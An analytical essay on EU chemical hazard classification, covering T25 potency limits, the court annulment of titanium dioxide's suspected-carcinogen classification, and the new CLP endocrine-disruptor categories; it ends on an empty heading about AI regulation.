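Defenders of IARC had already answered similar criticism. Pearce and more than a hundred other scientists wrote in *IARC Monographs* (2015) that identifying hazards is a necessary first step, which risk assessors can build on. IARC's 2019 preamble adds that a hazard is worth identifying even if current risks look low, because exposure is often poorly documented and new uses may increase it. If a solvent that factories used in sealed tanks later turns up in a household spray, the hazard finding is still valid, but a finding of low risk would have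 to be redone.

These replies work well for IARC, which publishes evaluations and leaves the response to governments. They are less convincing as a defence of EU laws that ban substances directly based on their category, because the later step may then never happen. Boobis and colleagues criticise both systems, but their examples of lost products and unnecessary costs apply better to the EU laws. Legislators could keep the evidence categories and change only the laws that refer to them.

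Their alternative would be slower. The Commission's Fitness Check found the same of specific risk assessments. Dose-response data are often much poorer than the evidence that a hazard exists, and companies usually know more than regulators about how people use a product. The ethanol review shows how long an assessment can take, even for one of the most studied substances in the world.

### Limiting a classification to one route

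CLP already has two ways to make a classification more precise. One is a hazard statement that names a single route of exposure, which is allowed only if there is conclusive proof that no other route causes the hazard. Nickel monoxide, for example, is a Category 1A carcinogen with the statement "May cause cancer by inhalation". Workers who read the label can see that the cancer hazard comes from breathing in the dust, not from touching the material.

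However, a label that warned only about swallowing ethanol would not lift the exclusion, because the category would stay the same and Article 5 applies to carcinogens in Category 1A or 1B whatever the route of exposure. Lawmakers would have to write the route into each law that uses the category, as the Commission tried and failed to do for cosmetics.

The standard of proof would also be hard to meet for ethanol. Part of the harm from drinking may be local, because ethanol and its breakdown product acetaldehyde touch the mouth and throat. But the liver, the breast and the unborn child are exposed through the blood, which ethanol also reaches from the skin. The new studies might show that hand rubs deliver too little ethanol to matter, but that would not prove that skin exposure is harmless at higher doses.

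### Specific concentration limits and the T25

The other adjustment is for potency. Under Article 10 of CLP, a specific concentration limit can replace the general 0.1% limit for Category 1A and 1B carcinogens. The specific limit can be lower for a potent carcinogen or higher for a weak one. Raising the limit requires conclusive evidence and is meant for exceptional cases.

EU guidance measures a carcinogen's potency mainly with the T25, which Dybing and colleagues proposed in 1997. The T25 is the daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that gives 25% of the animals a tumour at a particular site within their normal lifespan, after correcting for tumours they would have developed anyway. A lower T25 means a more potent carcinogen.

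Suppose that 2 of 50 untreated rats (4%) develop liver tumours, compared with 15 of 50 (30%) given 30 mg/kg of an invented substance F every day for life. F then causes liver tumours in (30 − 4) ÷ 96, or about 27%, of the rats that would otherwise have had none. If the effect is proportional to dose, the T25 is 30 × 25 ÷ 27.1, or about 28 mg/kg a day.

Under the guidance, a T25 of up to 1 means high potency, above 1 and up to 100 means medium, and above 100 means low. The table adds two more invented substances that produce the same tumour rates at different doses. All three are in Category 1B.

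| Substance | Daily dose in the study (mg/kg) | T25 (mg/kg a day) | Potency | Limit in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | 0.46 | High | 0.01% |
| F | 30 | 28 | Medium | 0.1% |
| G | 600 | 554 | Low | 1% |

A glue with 0.5% of substance G would need no cancer warning, while a glue with 0.05% of substance E would. The general limit would reverse these results. The adjustment is still coarse, because E is about 1,200 times as potent as G but its limit is only 100 times lower. Classifiers can move a substance to another potency group if, for instance, it causes tumours at many sites or its dose-response curve is unusually steep.

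A specific concentration limit helps most when a product contains a small amount of a weak carcinogen, such as a residue or an additive. It would do little for ethanol in disinfectants, because even if ethanol were treated as low potency, the limit would be around 1%, and a hand rub made to WHO's recipe contains 80% ethanol.

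## Titanium dioxide: a "suspected" classification annulled in court

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In 2019 the European Commission classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens by inhalation. Pigment and paint companies went to court, and in August 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed that the classification was void. The judges found that the EU's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) had relied on a rat study without showing that it had considered how the particles clump together, which affects how much space the dust takes up in the rats' lungs. They did not decide whether titanium dioxide causes cancer.

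### From France's proposal to RAC's opinion

In May 2016 ANSES, the French health and safety agency, proposed putting titanium dioxide in Category 1B by inhalation. The proposal covered particles of every size and shape, because the agency thought the data could not show which forms were responsible. A Category 1B classification could eventually have removed household paints from sale.

The public consultation drew 514 comments, according to ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017). Industry unanimously opposed any classification. Four national authorities broadly agreed with France, and a fifth preferred Category 2. RAC also chose Category 2, by consensus, in September 2017.

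Studies of swallowed titanium dioxide and of its effects on skin gave little cause for concern, so the dispute was about inhalation. The human evidence was weak. The largest study followed about 15,000 workers at 11 European companies. Their death rate from lung cancer was roughly 20% above national rates, but it did not rise with exposure, and many of the factories were in regions where lung cancer was already common. RAC did not take this as proof of safety, because it calculated that even on cautious assumptions, the dust in these workplaces would add only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of lung cancer. An increase that small is hard to detect when 5 to 7% of people get the disease anyway.

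That left the animal evidence, mainly two experiments in which rats breathed the dust for two years. Lee and colleagues (1985) tested particles 200 to 300 nanometres across. At 250 mg per cubic metre of air, 12 of 77 males and 13 of 74 females developed benign lung tumours, compared with 2 of 79 and none of 77 in the control groups. One exposed female had a malignant tumour. Tumours did not increase at 10 or 50 mg. The concentration that produced tumours was more than 350 times the highest average in the European factories.

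Heinrich and colleagues (1995) used much finer particles, 15 to 40 nanometres across, at only about 10 mg per cubic metre but for 18 hours a day instead of six. Of 100 exposed rats, 13 developed malignant lung tumours (adenocarcinomas), compared with 1 of 217 controls. The study was limited to female rats and a single concentration, which drifted between 7 and 15 mg per cubic metre. Mice in the same study had no more tumours than their controls, though they breathed the dust for a shorter time. ANSES itself gave the study a low reliability score, while RAC considered it reliable enough to use.

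In other experiments, researchers put titanium dioxide directly into rats' windpipes, and many of the animals developed tumours. This method delivers a large dose at once and bypasses the nose, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when animals breathe dusty air. The Heinrich study was therefore the best evidence that inhaled titanium dioxide could cause malignant tumours.

### Lung overload and the density of a clump

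Macrophages are scavenger cells that swallow particles in the air sacs and help carry them out of the lung. If they take in too many, they slow down and eventually stop moving. Dust then builds up and causes lasting inflammation, which produces reactive forms of oxygen that can damage the DNA of nearby cells. RAC thought the rats' tumours arose in this way rather than from direct contact between titanium dioxide and lung tissue, and that this mechanism probably had a practical threshold.

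Toxicologists call this state lung overload, and they disagree about what it means for people. If a rat's lungs have stopped clearing dust, its tumours may not predict anything about a worker whose lungs work normally. But a test that avoids overload entirely may leave less dust in the rats' lungs than some workers have in theirs. Coal miners have had 10 to 20 mg of dust per gram of lung, and rats reach the upper end of that range only when their clearance has almost stopped. RAC therefore accepted some overload, and had to judge whether the Heinrich rats had too much.

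It did this using a method by the toxicologist Morrow, who estimated that a rat's lungs contain about 25 million macrophages with a total volume of 25 cubic millimetres. Clearance slows markedly when particles fill 6% of that volume, and nearly stops at about 60%, or 15 cubic millimetres.

After two years, the Heinrich rats had about 40 mg of titanium dioxide in their lungs. RAC converted this mass to a volume by dividing it by 4.3 mg per cubic millimetre, the density of solid titanium dioxide. The result was 9.3 cubic millimetres, or 37% of the macrophages' volume, which RAC rounded to 40%. By this calculation, the rats were overloaded, but well short of the point where clearance stops.

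However, particles this small tend to clump together, with gaps between them. A cubic millimetre of clumps contains less titanium dioxide than a cubic millimetre of solid, so the same 40 mg takes up more room. The table repeats the calculation with lower densities, chosen here for illustration.

| Assumed density (mg per cubic millimetre) | Volume of 40 mg (cubic millimetres) | Share of macrophage volume |
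|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (RAC's value) | 9.3 | 37% |
| 2.7 | 14.8 | 59% |
| 2.0 | 20.0 | 80% |
| 1.6 | 25.0 | 100% |

The result exceeds 60% once the density falls below about 2.7, which happens when gaps make up 38% of a clump. Clumps can easily have gaps that large, since even identical balls shaken in a box until they stop settling leave about 36% of the space empty, and loose clumps leave more. But clumps might break up or get squeezed together inside a macrophage, so nobody can simply look up the right density. Morrow's limits are also rough, and RAC acknowledged that his method might not be generally accepted.

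The choice of density makes no difference to the Lee study. At the concentration that caused tumours, the rats had 665 mg of titanium dioxide in their lungs, and even at a density of 4.3 g/cm³ this is about six times the volume of all their macrophages. If the Heinrich rats were also over the limit, RAC had no inhalation study that found tumours below the limit.

RAC did have a measure of overload that did not depend on density. Unexposed rats cleared half of a test dose of particles from their lungs in 61 to 93 days, while exposed rats took about a year. Clearance had slowed severely but not stopped, which gives RAC's conclusion some independent support. This support is not decisive, because OECD guidance discourages tests that push this clearance time beyond roughly a year. RAC noted, however, that the guidance does not justify that figure.

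### What Category 2 required

The Commission followed RAC in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/217, which it adopted in October 2019 and published in February 2020. It limited the classification to titanium dioxide in powder form with at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across, small enough to breathe in. Suppliers had to comply from 1 October 2021. The main duties were as follows:

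- Labels on the powder needed the Category 2 cancer warning, limited to inhalation. The same applied to powder mixtures with at least 1% of titanium dioxide in particles of that size.
- Liquid paints and other liquid mixtures did not count as carcinogenic. If they contained at least 1% of the fine particles, though, their labels had to warn of hazardous droplets during spraying.
- Solid mixtures with at least 1% titanium dioxide needed a similar warning about dust.
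- Waste powder with at least 1% of the classified titanium dioxide could count as hazardous waste, which is more expensive to handle.
- Cosmetics could contain the powder only in uses that the SCCS had found safe.

A German demolition company and a related recycling firm, both called Ettengruber, were among the parties in the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). They probably joined the case because of the rules on waste, since knocking down painted walls makes a lot of dust.

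The Commission also explained in a note to the entry that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to significantly impair their lungs' ability to clear particles. It added that this described the hazard and was not a criterion for classification. The companies later argued that a hazard that depended on this condition was not a property of titanium dioxide.

### The General Court's two grounds

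Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment brought three cases in 2020. ECHA and several member states supported the Commission. The General Court, which hears such challenges first, annulled the classification on 23 November 2022. *The General Court annulls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) summarises the court's two grounds.

One ground for the annulment was a manifest error in assessing the Heinrich study. EU courts give regulators wide discretion over complex science and step in only if an error is clear. The General Court held that RAC had overlooked that the particles tend to clump, and that the clumps are less dense and take up more space. This made RAC's conclusion that the lung overload in the study was acceptable "implausible". The Commission made the same error by adopting that conclusion.

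The other ground was that CLP allows a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the intrinsic property to cause cancer. The General Court read "intrinsic" literally, to mean a property that the substance has "in and of itself". The hazard of titanium dioxide depended on the form, size and quantity of the particles and arose only in overloaded lungs. RAC had called this toxicity "non-intrinsic in a classical sense", but thought it should still count towards classification.

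Either ground would have been enough to annul the classification. RAC could correct an error about density in a new opinion, but if the hazard is not intrinsic, no further rat study would justify classifying titanium dioxide as a carcinogen under CLP.

### The appeal

France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice. Before the Court ruled, Advocate General Ćapeta gave an independent, non-binding opinion on 6 February 2025. She recommended setting the annulment aside and sending the case back to the General Court to deal with the companies' remaining arguments.

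Ćapeta thought the General Court had annulled the classification because it disagreed with RAC's choice of density. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) quotes her as writing, "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists." She conceded that RAC had not clearly explained why it used the standard density when it knew about the clumping. But she argued that a poor explanation did not prove RAC had ignored the issue, and that a court should overturn the choice itself only if it was scientifically impossible. She also rejected the idea that one study could be "decisive", since classifiers are supposed to weigh all the evidence together.

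On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals. It agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had exceeded its powers by deciding for itself that the standard density was inappropriate, a scientific assessment that was up to RAC and the Commission. But it upheld the annulment on narrower grounds, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) summarises. Regulators have to show that they took all relevant factors into account, and RAC had not done so for the clumping.

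RAC knew that the particles clump. It mentions this early in its opinion, when discussing the size of the airborne particles and where in the lung they would settle. Several pages later, it uses a density of 4.3 in the overload calculation without mentioning clumps. Ćapeta considered this explanation inadequate. In the passages that Kila quotes, the Court of Justice found nothing in the opinion to show that RAC had considered the clumping when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty about the right value did not excuse RAC from addressing the clumping.

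The Court also rejected the argument about decisive studies. Weighing all the evidence together still allows some studies to count more than others. RAC had relied most on the Heinrich study, which it accepted on the basis of Morrow's calculation. *Titanium dioxide* (2025), an analysis by the Belgian law firm ALTIUS, points out that calling a study decisive does not imply that RAC ignored the rest.

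The Court did not rule on the intrinsic-property ground. It noted that the General Court had discussed this only for the sake of completeness, and the failure to consider clumping was enough to support the annulment. The trade magazine European Coatings wrongly reported that the judgment confirmed the General Court's view that titanium dioxide has no intrinsic carcinogenic properties.

Under the courts' rules, the annulment of a regulation takes effect only once any appeal has failed, so the warnings stayed compulsory after the 2022 ruling and applied for almost four years in total. The carcinogen entry lapsed in August 2025, and the classification no longer made waste hazardous. The explanatory notes and the special warnings for liquid and solid mixtures lapsed at the same time, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide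 as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirmed in December. The EU's ban on titanium dioxide as a food colour, a separate decision based on other evidence, is still in force.

### Can the hazard of a dust be "intrinsic"?

The Court of Justice left this question open, so the General Court's strict reading has not been overruled, but Ćapeta's opinion gives regulators a detailed case against it. She argued that intrinsic properties include hazards that come from a substance's form, physical state or use, not only from its chemical composition. A narrower reading would leave people unprotected against some real hazards, contrary to the purpose of CLP.

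The General Court's point about quantity is unconvincing. Most poisons do harm only in doses large enough to overwhelm the body's defences, and how much people inhale is a matter of risk rather than hazard. If a hazard stopped being intrinsic because it required a high dose, carcinogens with a safe threshold could escape classification too. Particle size is not a good reason to annul the classification either, since CLP requires classifiers to consider the forms in which people use a substance.

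A better argument against the classification is that the cancer findings may not be specific to titanium dioxide. Many dusts that barely dissolve and are otherwise not very toxic seem to overload rats' lungs in the same way. ECHA acknowledged in its replies to the consultation that the findings might apply to this whole group. If so, the hazard comes from breathing too much of any such dust, and it is odd to put a warning on only one.

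Yet a hazard can be common to many substances and still be a property of each. Many acids burn the skin by the same mechanism, and each of them needs a warning. If other dusts have the same effect as titanium dioxide, that could just as well be a reason to classify more of them. A limit on dust in workplace air might still be more useful than either approach, because it would protect workers whatever the dust was made of.

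Makers of other low-toxicity powders can rely on the General Court's reasoning if someone proposes to classify their product. It will probably take another case to find out whether the Court of Justice agrees.

### What a "suspected" finding has to withstand

The lower standard of proof for Category 2 did not prevent the annulment, because RAC still had to explain how it had judged the studies.

The Court's requirement was quite modest, but RAC's failure to explain its reasoning helped undo the classification more than nine years after France proposed it. RAC might have kept the density of 4.3 if it had given a reason, such as evidence that clumps break up in the lung. It could also have repeated the calculation with a lower value and explained why the study was still informative, perhaps because the measured clearance had not stopped. A court would then have had to defer to RAC's judgement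 unless the error was manifest.

Industry saw the judgment as a major victory. Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented many of the companies, called it a "landmark". Kila, a lawyer at another firm that advises businesses, welcomes it because it means regulators cannot use scientific uncertainty as a blanket justification. She also thinks Ćapeta's test of scientific impossibility would have made judicial review largely ineffective. Her objection to the test is fair, particularly since so many duties follow automatically from the category. A court may be the only body outside the procedure that ever checks how RAC used the tumour data.

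Some industry claims go too far. The American Chemistry Council's *Titanium Dioxide Ruling Emphasizes Scientific Evidence as Basis for Regulation* concludes that "the science did not support the classification". After the first ruling, the titanium dioxide manufacturers' association said that the General Court had found the substance not to be a Category 2 carcinogen (TDMA, 2022). That was closer to the truth at the time, because the General Court had relied on the intrinsic-property ground. But the Court of Justice's final judgment rests on a gap in RAC's reasoning, and nobody has established what RAC would have concluded without that gap. IARC still classifies titanium dioxide in Group 2B, based on sufficient evidence in animals and inadequate evidence in humans.

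In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch takes the opposite view, calling the judgment a setback for public health and accusing industry of refusing to give the authorities adequate information about the nano-sized forms. If that is true, it is a serious problem, because companies could benefit in court from an information gap they helped create. They were certainly well placed to know how the particles behave. The powder in the Heinrich study was a commercial product of Degussa, whose successor, Evonik, was on the winning side.

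The Court of Justice says that judges may check whether RAC considered a relevant factor, but not whether it reached the right answer. ALTIUS calls this distinction subtle, since finding an error often means examining the same considerations that determine the correct result. To decide that clumping was relevant, the judges had to know something about particles and lungs. That was easy in this case because nobody disputed that the particles clump, and the effect on volume is simple arithmetic. It will be harder when experts disagree about whether a factor matters.

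RAC now has good reason to write longer opinions. A company with enough money can search an opinion for details the committee failed to discuss, although it must still show that the omission could have changed the result. Fuller explanations would help readers as well as judges, but they take time, and the procedure is already slow.

The judgment does not prevent a new proposal, but a national authority would need a better account of the overload and an answer to the General Court on intrinsic properties. Speciality Chemicals Magazine expects the judgment to rule out a REACH restriction on the pigment for the foreseeable future. Until there is a new harmonised entry, a supplier who thinks the rat studies meet the Category 2 criteria still has to put the cancer warning on the label.

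## Endocrine disruptors: evidence categories added before most of their duties

An endocrine disruptor is a substance that harms people or animals by interfering with their hormones. In 2017 and 2018 the Commission set a yes-or-no test for biocides and pesticides that did not grade the evidence. In 2023 the EU added two evidence categories to CLP, known or presumed (Category 1) and suspected (Category 2). Few other laws refer to these categories yet, so they mostly affect labels and paperwork.

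### What has to be shown

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023), which added the categories to CLP, builds on a definition that the World Health Organization published in 2002. It requires evidence of three things:

- **Endocrine activity.** The substance interacts with the hormone system in a way that could alter how it works.
- **An adverse effect.** An intact organism or its offspring changes in a way that impairs how the body functions or makes it more vulnerable, for example in growth or reproduction.
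- **A biologically plausible link.** Existing knowledge explains how the activity could cause the effect.

The insecticide ethiprole shows how these fit together. *Comments on Transfer ATP regarding harmonised classification of EDC, PBT and vPvB* (2026), a submission by the environmental campaign groups EEB and PAN Europe, summarises the European Food Safety Authority's 2024 assessment. Ethiprole showed endocrine activity in rats, lowering the thyroid hormone T4 in their blood and raising TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Their thyroids also became heavier and the cells in them enlarged, which the authority counted as an adverse effect. The link between the two is well-established physiology, since the pituitary responds to low T4 by releasing more TSH, and a thyroid under constant stimulation grows. Under CLP, this kind of general knowledge is enough to establish the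 link without data on the substance itself.

A substance that binds to an oestrogen receptor in a laboratory dish has endocrine activity, but without an adverse effect it is not an endocrine disruptor. An adverse effect also does not count if it is only a non-specific result of other toxicity. For example, if a high dose makes rats so ill that they stop eating, that alone may disturb their reproductive cycles.

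Companies often object that rats' thyroids are more easily disrupted than people's, partly because rats clear T4 from the blood much faster. Under the criteria, conclusive proof that the effect is irrelevant to humans rules out classification for human health. If there is only "serious doubt" about its relevance, Category 2 may be more appropriate than Category 1. As with carcinogens, a lack of knowledge about human relevance does not help the company's case.

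### Why the Commission first chose yes or no

EU pesticide law banned endocrine disruptors before it defined them. The 2009 pesticide regulation barred their approval unless exposure was negligible, and the 2012 biocide regulation also excluded them, with derogations. Both laws told the Commission to set scientific criteria by December 2013. Until it did, an interim rule treated a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it was in Category 2 (suspected) for both cancer and reproductive toxicity, even without evidence that it affected hormones.

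The Commission missed the deadline. Sweden took it to court over the biocide criteria, and the General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. In June 2014, the Commission had published a roadmap with four options. The first kept the interim rule, and the second set a single test based on the WHO definition. The third added categories to that test for suspected endocrine disruptors and for substances with endocrine activity but no known adverse effect. The fourth added potency to the single test, so that weak endocrine disruptors would not be banned.

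Environmental groups and the Endocrine Society, a professional body of hormone researchers, favoured the option with categories. It would have matched the treatment of carcinogens, and companies and authorities could have used a public list of suspected disruptors to decide which substances to test next. Pesticide makers wanted potency to count, because otherwise regulators could ban a useful product that affected hormones only at doses nobody would encounter. Industry groups also feared that retailers would treat a list of suspected disruptors as a blacklist.

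For its June 2016 impact assessment, the Commission used existing data to screen about 600 substances against the four options. The screening was much quicker than a full assessment of each substance, and could only indicate how many substances an option might affect. The Commission could not estimate how much disease each option would prevent, because nobody knew how much of any disease these substances caused.

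The two laws exclude endocrine disruptors but attach no equivalent consequence to suspected ones, so the second and third options would have excluded the same substances. The Commission concluded that the extra evidence categories would make the law less certain without clearly improving protection. It also rejected potency as a criterion, which it considered part of assessing risk rather than identifying a hazard.

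This reasoning is sound for the approval decision itself. If the only possible response is to exclude a substance, calling a substance that stays on the market "suspected" makes little difference to that decision. The argument that a list would guide further testing is also weaker for pesticides than for most chemicals, because applicants already have to submit many studies and authorities can ask for more.

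However, with only a single test, the exact wording mattered a lot. The Commission's first draft, in 2016, covered substances "known to cause" an adverse effect relevant to human health. Endocrinologists objected that this could require proof of harm in people, and later drafts dropped the phrase. In October 2017 the European Parliament vetoed a version of the pesticide criteria because it exempted some substances designed to disrupt the hormones of pests.

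The Commission adopted the biocide criteria in September 2017 and the final pesticide criteria in April 2018. Both require an adverse effect, an endocrine mode of action and a plausible link between the two. They did not change the rules for other products. HBW Insight's *EC Releases Endocrine-Disruptor Criteria, Drawing Heavily On WHO Definitions* notes that the criteria had no direct effect on cosmetics but might signal how the Commission would approach those products.

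### The return of the suspected category

In 2020 the Commission's Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability called for one way of identifying endocrine disruptors across all EU law, partly so that they could be regulated in consumer products, according to EUbusiness. The Commission adopted two new hazard classes in December 2022 and published them in March 2023. One class covers human health and the other the environment, and each has two categories. The Commission explains the categories in a single recital, which says that the evidence "may be of different scientific strength".

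CLP's role in labelling helps explain the change. A pesticide authority must either approve or refuse a substance, but a supplier can put a milder warning on a label. Category 2 would therefore be useful in CLP even if no other law used it.

The table compares how the three schemes treat the same evidence.

| Evidence | Categories proposed in 2014 | Biocide and pesticide criteria | CLP since 2023 |
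|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing evidence of activity, adverse effect and link | Endocrine disruptor | Yes | Category 1 |
| Evidence of all three, but less convincing | Suspected | Usually no | Category 2 |
| Activity only | Endocrine active | No | Not classified |

Category 1 combines the known and presumed levels, which the carcinogen scheme separates into 1A and 1B. Combining them loses little, because most EU laws treat known and presumed carcinogens alike. The evidence can come from people, animals, or non-animal methods that predict harm equally well. Non-animal methods could become important if laboratories develop good enough ones, because the usual animal studies are slow and expensive.

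Category 2 still requires some evidence of all three elements, but it applies when the evidence of activity and adverse effect is "not sufficiently convincing" for Category 1. The regulation doesn't specify what would be convincing. The carcinogen criteria include a rule of thumb, such as tumours in two species or in two independent studies, but for endocrine disruptors experts have to judge the quality and consistency of the data without one.

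For the environmental class, the effect must also matter to a population or subpopulation of animals. A hormone change that stops fish breeding would qualify, but one that slightly alters the colour of a few fish might not. Evidence from one class also counts in assessing the other, so a study of fish can contribute to a finding about people.

The same regulation added classes for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances, which break down slowly and build up in living things, but it did not divide these classes into evidence categories. A substance meets the persistence criterion if, for example, its half-life in sea water is more than 60 days. The European Commission argued that the PBT criteria already require strong evidence, and that adding a category based on screening data would lead to too many substances being classified. It could have made a similar objection to the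 lower category for endocrine disruptors, which covers suspected ones, though that category still requires evidence of an adverse effect.

An endocrine disruptor in Category 1, but not Category 2, automatically meets the toxicity criterion for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances. A persistent, bioaccumulative substance could therefore be classified as PBT because a new study strengthened the evidence that it disrupts hormones.

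### Labels, mixtures and dates

The labels follow the pattern for carcinogens, as do the rules for mixtures.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal word | Danger | Warning |
| Statement for human health | EUH380, "May cause endocrine disruption in humans" | EUH381, "Suspected of causing endocrine disruption in humans" |
| Statement for the environment | EUH430, which replaces "in humans" with "in the environment" | EUH431, with the same replacement |
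| Mixture takes the category from | 0.1% | 1% |

The codes start with "EUH" because the statements exist only in the EU. DGUV's *Regulatory provisions*, a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers, points out that the GHS has no class for endocrine disruptors. A product made in the United States may therefore need this warning in Europe but not at home. The warning also has no pictogram, because the European Commission wants to wait for the UN to agree on one so that the EU doesn't adopt a symbol that other countries later reject.

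New substances have had to comply since 1 May 2025, and the deadline for those already on the market was 1 November 2026. For mixtures, the corresponding dates are 1 May 2026 and 1 May 2028. A drum of a pure endocrine disruptor therefore needs the warning now, but a glue that contains 5% of it and was on sale before May 2026 doesn't need one until May 2028.

*New CLP Hazard Classes* (Palermo, 2026) explains that the November deadline also affects the safety dossiers that companies submit under REACH. After the transition, the default entry for the new classes, "hazard class not assessed", is no longer acceptable. A company that decides a substance does not meet the criteria should give its reasons, though it may cite a lack of data. This helps authorities tell tested substances from untested ones, but buyers still cannot tell them apart.

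Most substances probably lack data on endocrine disruption. More than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures are registered worldwide, but only a small fraction have been tested for it, according to Personal Care Insights' *UN report names personal care among top uses of endocrine-disrupting chemicals* (2026), which covers a joint review by the UN Environment Programme and WHO.

### Which laws use the new categories

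Some laws refer to the CLP categories, and some restrict endocrine disruptors under their own criteria. Several of the laws with the strictest duties for carcinogens have no automatic rule for endocrine disruptors.

| Law | Consequence for an endocrine disruptor | Does it depend on the new CLP categories? |
|---|---|---|
| General directive on chemicals at work | Employer must assess and control the risk | Yes, both human health categories |
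| New toy regulation, from August 2030 | Ban with derogations | Yes, both human health categories |
| Ecodesign and packaging laws | Counts as a "substance of concern", which can bring duties to disclose or minimise it | Yes, both categories |
| Medical devices | Some devices, such as implants, need a justification and a label above 0.1% | No, uses findings under REACH or the biocide criteria |
| Pesticides | No approval unless exposure is negligible | No, uses the 2018 criteria |
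| Biocides | No approval without a derogation | No, uses the 2017 criteria |
| REACH list of substances of very high concern | Eligible if the concern is equivalent to that for a carcinogen | No, authorities must make the case for each substance |
| REACH fast-track limits and ban on sales to the public | None | No |
| Worker directive on carcinogens | None | No |
| Cosmetics | No automatic ban | No |

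*Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances*, an account by the law firm Keller and Heckman, predicts that more laws will refer to harmonised classifications for endocrine disruption in the coming years, including those on cosmetics and materials that touch food. Even without an automatic link, a classification gives authorities a reason to consider restricting the substance under REACH.

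The gap is still large for the first substances to go through the procedure. RAC has backed proposals to classify resorcinol and propylparaben as endocrine disruptors, according to *EU empfiehlt neue Einstufungen für bedenkliche Chemikalien* (2026), an article by the environmental charity CHEM Trust. Resorcinol has many uses, including in cosmetics, and ANSES had proposed Category 1 for human health. Propylparaben, a preservative, is still legal in EU cosmetics within concentration limits, according to Personal Care Insights.

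If the Commission added both to CLP's list, cosmetics makers could keep using them under current rules, because the ban that removed TPO from nail gels covers only CMR substances. Shoppers would not see the new warning on a face cream, because CLP does not apply to finished cosmetics. The Commission could still restrict an ingredient if the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety found a risk, as it can for any other substance.

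The link to REACH was supposed to come with a general reform of that law. Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced on 27 April 2026 that the Commission had shelved the reform, according to ChemAnalyst's *European Commission Puts Plans to Tighten Chemical Regulations on Hold*. Two months later EEB and HEAL (2026), representing environmental and health groups, asked for existing powers to be used instead to restrict whole groups of known endocrine disruptors, such as bisphenols and phthalates, which are used in plastics. These restrictions don't require the new categories, but authorities have to prepare a case for each group, which is slower than an automatic rule.

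For many substances, then, the label is the main result of classification, and its effect is uncertain. When the Commission was drafting its wider reform of CLP, its internal review board asked it to clarify how labels affect consumer behaviour. The *Impact Assessment Report* (European Commission, 2022) says that the Commission could offer only a rough guess. Labels may have more effect on manufacturers, who might drop an ingredient to avoid the warning or because they expect a later ban.

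Adding the duties later lets lawmakers see which substances fall into each category before they decide what to ban, and lets RAC settle how to read the criteria while less depends on the result. But it may also leave people exposed for years to substances that authorities already consider harmful. Nor does the delay remove the pressure on RAC, since companies can see that more duties are coming.

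### Moving old findings into CLP

EU authorities had identified many endocrine disruptors before the new classes existed. Article 37(7) of CLP, added in 2024, requires the Commission to move those findings into the list of harmonised classifications, along with earlier findings on PBT substances and on very persistent, very bioaccumulative ones. These findings come from REACH, pesticide law and biocide law, and cover more than a hundred substances. The Commission presents the transfer as part of its "one substance, one assessment" policy, according to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025).

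Endocrine disruptors transferred in this way go into Category 1. The older tests gave only a yes or a no, so they did not separate firm findings from borderline ones. If assessors accepted a borderline case in 2020, it now becomes a known or presumed endocrine disruptor, although they might have preferred "suspected" had it been an option. A case that narrowly failed does not transfer.

The Commission missed its deadline of 11 June 2026. According to Keller and Heckman, it told national authorities at a July meeting that it would adopt the transfer as soon as possible, without another round of discussion in the autumn. It has confirmed that there will be a public consultation, and its starting point is to give companies 18 months to comply. If the act entered into force in March 2027, for instance, its classifications would become binding in September 2028.

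Keller and Heckman warn that some findings may be out of date by then. Companies disputed a number of them at the time, especially those under pesticide and biocide law, and newer studies may show that certain substances do not meet the criteria. Suppliers must still use the classification once the transfer takes effect, and they can object beforehand only through the consultation. Afterwards, a company with new evidence has to persuade a national authority to propose a change.

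EEB and PAN Europe consider the transfer "merely a procedural step", because experts have already examined each substance. They asked for a six-month transition, arguing that companies had known about the latest findings since at least June 2025. They also objected that the Commission had removed several substances, including ethiprole, from its draft list. The authority had made the same kind of scientific finding for ethiprole as for other pesticides, but had assessed it only to decide how much residue imported rice could contain. The Commission's view was that Article 37(7) does not cover a pesticide if nobody has applied for its approval in the EU.

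Iodine and povidone-iodine, a common antiseptic, were also removed. The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones, but too much can disturb the gland, so this essential nutrient can also be an endocrine disruptor. As with ethanol, a classification based on hazard alone would not show which uses are dangerous.

The sharpest dispute EEB and PAN Europe describe is over two Bayer weedkillers, flufenacet and metribuzin. Bayer disagrees with the finding that they are endocrine disruptors and wants a new assessment. On flufenacet, it says a study of brain development in young animals found no adverse effect. The campaign groups reply that the study did find effects, even at the low dose. On metribuzin, Bayer points out that RAC had not classified it for organ damage from repeated exposure. The groups reply that this is a different hazard class and that a further study confirmed changes in thyroid hormones.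 They add that the expert group had already considered the companies' argument that the thyroid effects were harmless or irrelevant to humans.

This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, Bayer is mostly asking for a second opinion on old evidence. Sending every such case to RAC would defeat the purpose of the transfer, since each opinion can take 18 months. Keller and Heckman's concern about newer data is more persuasive, because the original assessors could not have considered studies that did not exist. The Commission could use the consultation to separate the two objections, holding back an entry only if a company submits a relevant new study. That would delay a few substances without reopening the rest.

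## How AI rules now act on uncertain evidence of dangerous capability

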